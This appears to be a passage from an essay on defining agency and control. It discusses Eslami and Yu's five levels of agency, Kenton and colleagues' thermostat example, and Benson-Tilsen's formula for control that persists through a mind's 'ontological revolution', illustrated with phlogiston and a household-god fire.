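1. The system follows a fixed rule, or switches rules only as its designers laid down.
2. It adjusts its own settings and keeps a memory.
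3. It chooses between ready-made strategies or tools.
4. It rearranges its own components, for example by adding a planner between its sensors and its motors.
5. It revises its goals or designs new ways of controlling.

An ordinary thermostat is at the first level. Eslami and Yu would say that it can be fully autonomous, because it runs the heater without help, but that it isn't agentic, because it can't change how it does so. This fits well with how engineers talk. Something can be a controller without being an agent, which also needs some control over its own rule.

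Kenton and colleagues' definition sounds similar to Eslami and Yu's but gives different results. Kenton and colleagues were willing to count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent, while Eslami and Yu treat everything the designers did as fixed before the system starts. Eslami and Yu also don't require a system's changes to its rule to be improvements. A thermostat that altered its own gain at random would have some authority over its rule, but it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test because the alterations wouldn't depend on what its heater did.

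More agency can even reduce control. Eslami and Yu explain that a system can usually remain stable while adjusting its settings, if it does so slowly enough, or while switching strategies, if it does so rarely enough. Doing both at once, with delays in between, can destabilize a system that would have coped with either alone. The fixed thermostat avoids this danger because its way of heating a room never changes.

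It is also unclear what counts as the rule. When a thermostat detects that its heater has started to cool the room, we can say that it changes its rule from "heat when cold" to the opposite. We can equally well say that it always follows one longer rule, which takes into account how the room responded last time. The device is the same in both cases, so whether it has agency seems to depend on where we draw the line between a rule and the information the rule uses. Eslami and Yu draw it by listing which settings, strategies, connections and goals count as decisions. An engineer can usually get such a list from a device's design, but we have no design to consult for an animal.

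### Control instead of values

This problem was acute for Benson-Tilsen because he wanted to understand minds that might be very unlike ours. He described control as something like what happens when values or drives have an effect, but he preferred to write about control because he thought that talk of values assumes too much.

Benson-Tilsen saw a tension between two ways of describing a mind. We can describe the outcomes it brings about, which is easiest if we imagine having the same desire and work out what we would do. But imagining this assumes that the mind has something like our desires and our way of acting on them. We can instead describe its dynamics, meaning how its parts affect one another over time. He chose dynamics because it seemed to him more agnostic. He thought it might also be promising to do the opposite, starting with a unified agent and then loosening that picture to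 cover minds whose parts don't all work together.

In that second spirit he offered another definition, which varies a formula of the AI alignment researcher Sam Eisenstat. It concerns what Benson-Tilsen calls an ontological revolution, in which a mind replaces the basic concepts it uses to describe the world. Suppose X is an element of the mind, Y is something described in the old concepts, and Z is what takes Y's place afterwards. Then C is control if

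C(X, Y) holds before the revolution, and C(X, Z) holds after it,

where X and C stay the same but Y and Z differ. In other words, control is a relation that stays fixed, along with the thing that does the controlling, when the mind replaces the concepts that describe its target.

The same post illustrates this with a man who keeps his house warm by burning materials that his alchemical handbook lists as high in phlogiston, a substance that people once thought escaped from burning things. After he learns about oxygen, he keeps burning the same materials, but now thinks of them as things that oxidize quickly. X is his wish for a warm house, Y is phlogiston-rich fuel, and Z is fuel that oxidizes quickly. His wish determines what he burns both before and after he changes his theory.

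The formula doesn't mention an agent, and we can stretch it to cover a thermostat. A thermostat has no concepts to replace, but an owner might replace the gas furnace it switches with an electric heater. The same thermostat would then switch a different device on and off in the same way.

As a definition, though, the formula leaves out most of what we wanted to know, because many relations stay fixed through a change of theory without being control. For instance, the man's wish for warmth came before his present fire, and that will still be true after he stops believing in phlogiston. We would need to know which relations were candidates for control before we could use the formula to choose among them.

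The formula may also be too strict. Suppose a woman keeps a fire burning all winter because she wants to please a household god. If she stops believing in the god, she loses that wish and lets the fire go out. By the formula, her wish never controlled the fire, because it didn't survive the ontological revolution. Yet she carried logs every night for months because of it. Elsewhere in the same post, Benson-Tilsen lists "control stability" as a property that control can have and defines it by asking whether the control continues after an ontological revolution, which makes sense only if some control does not.
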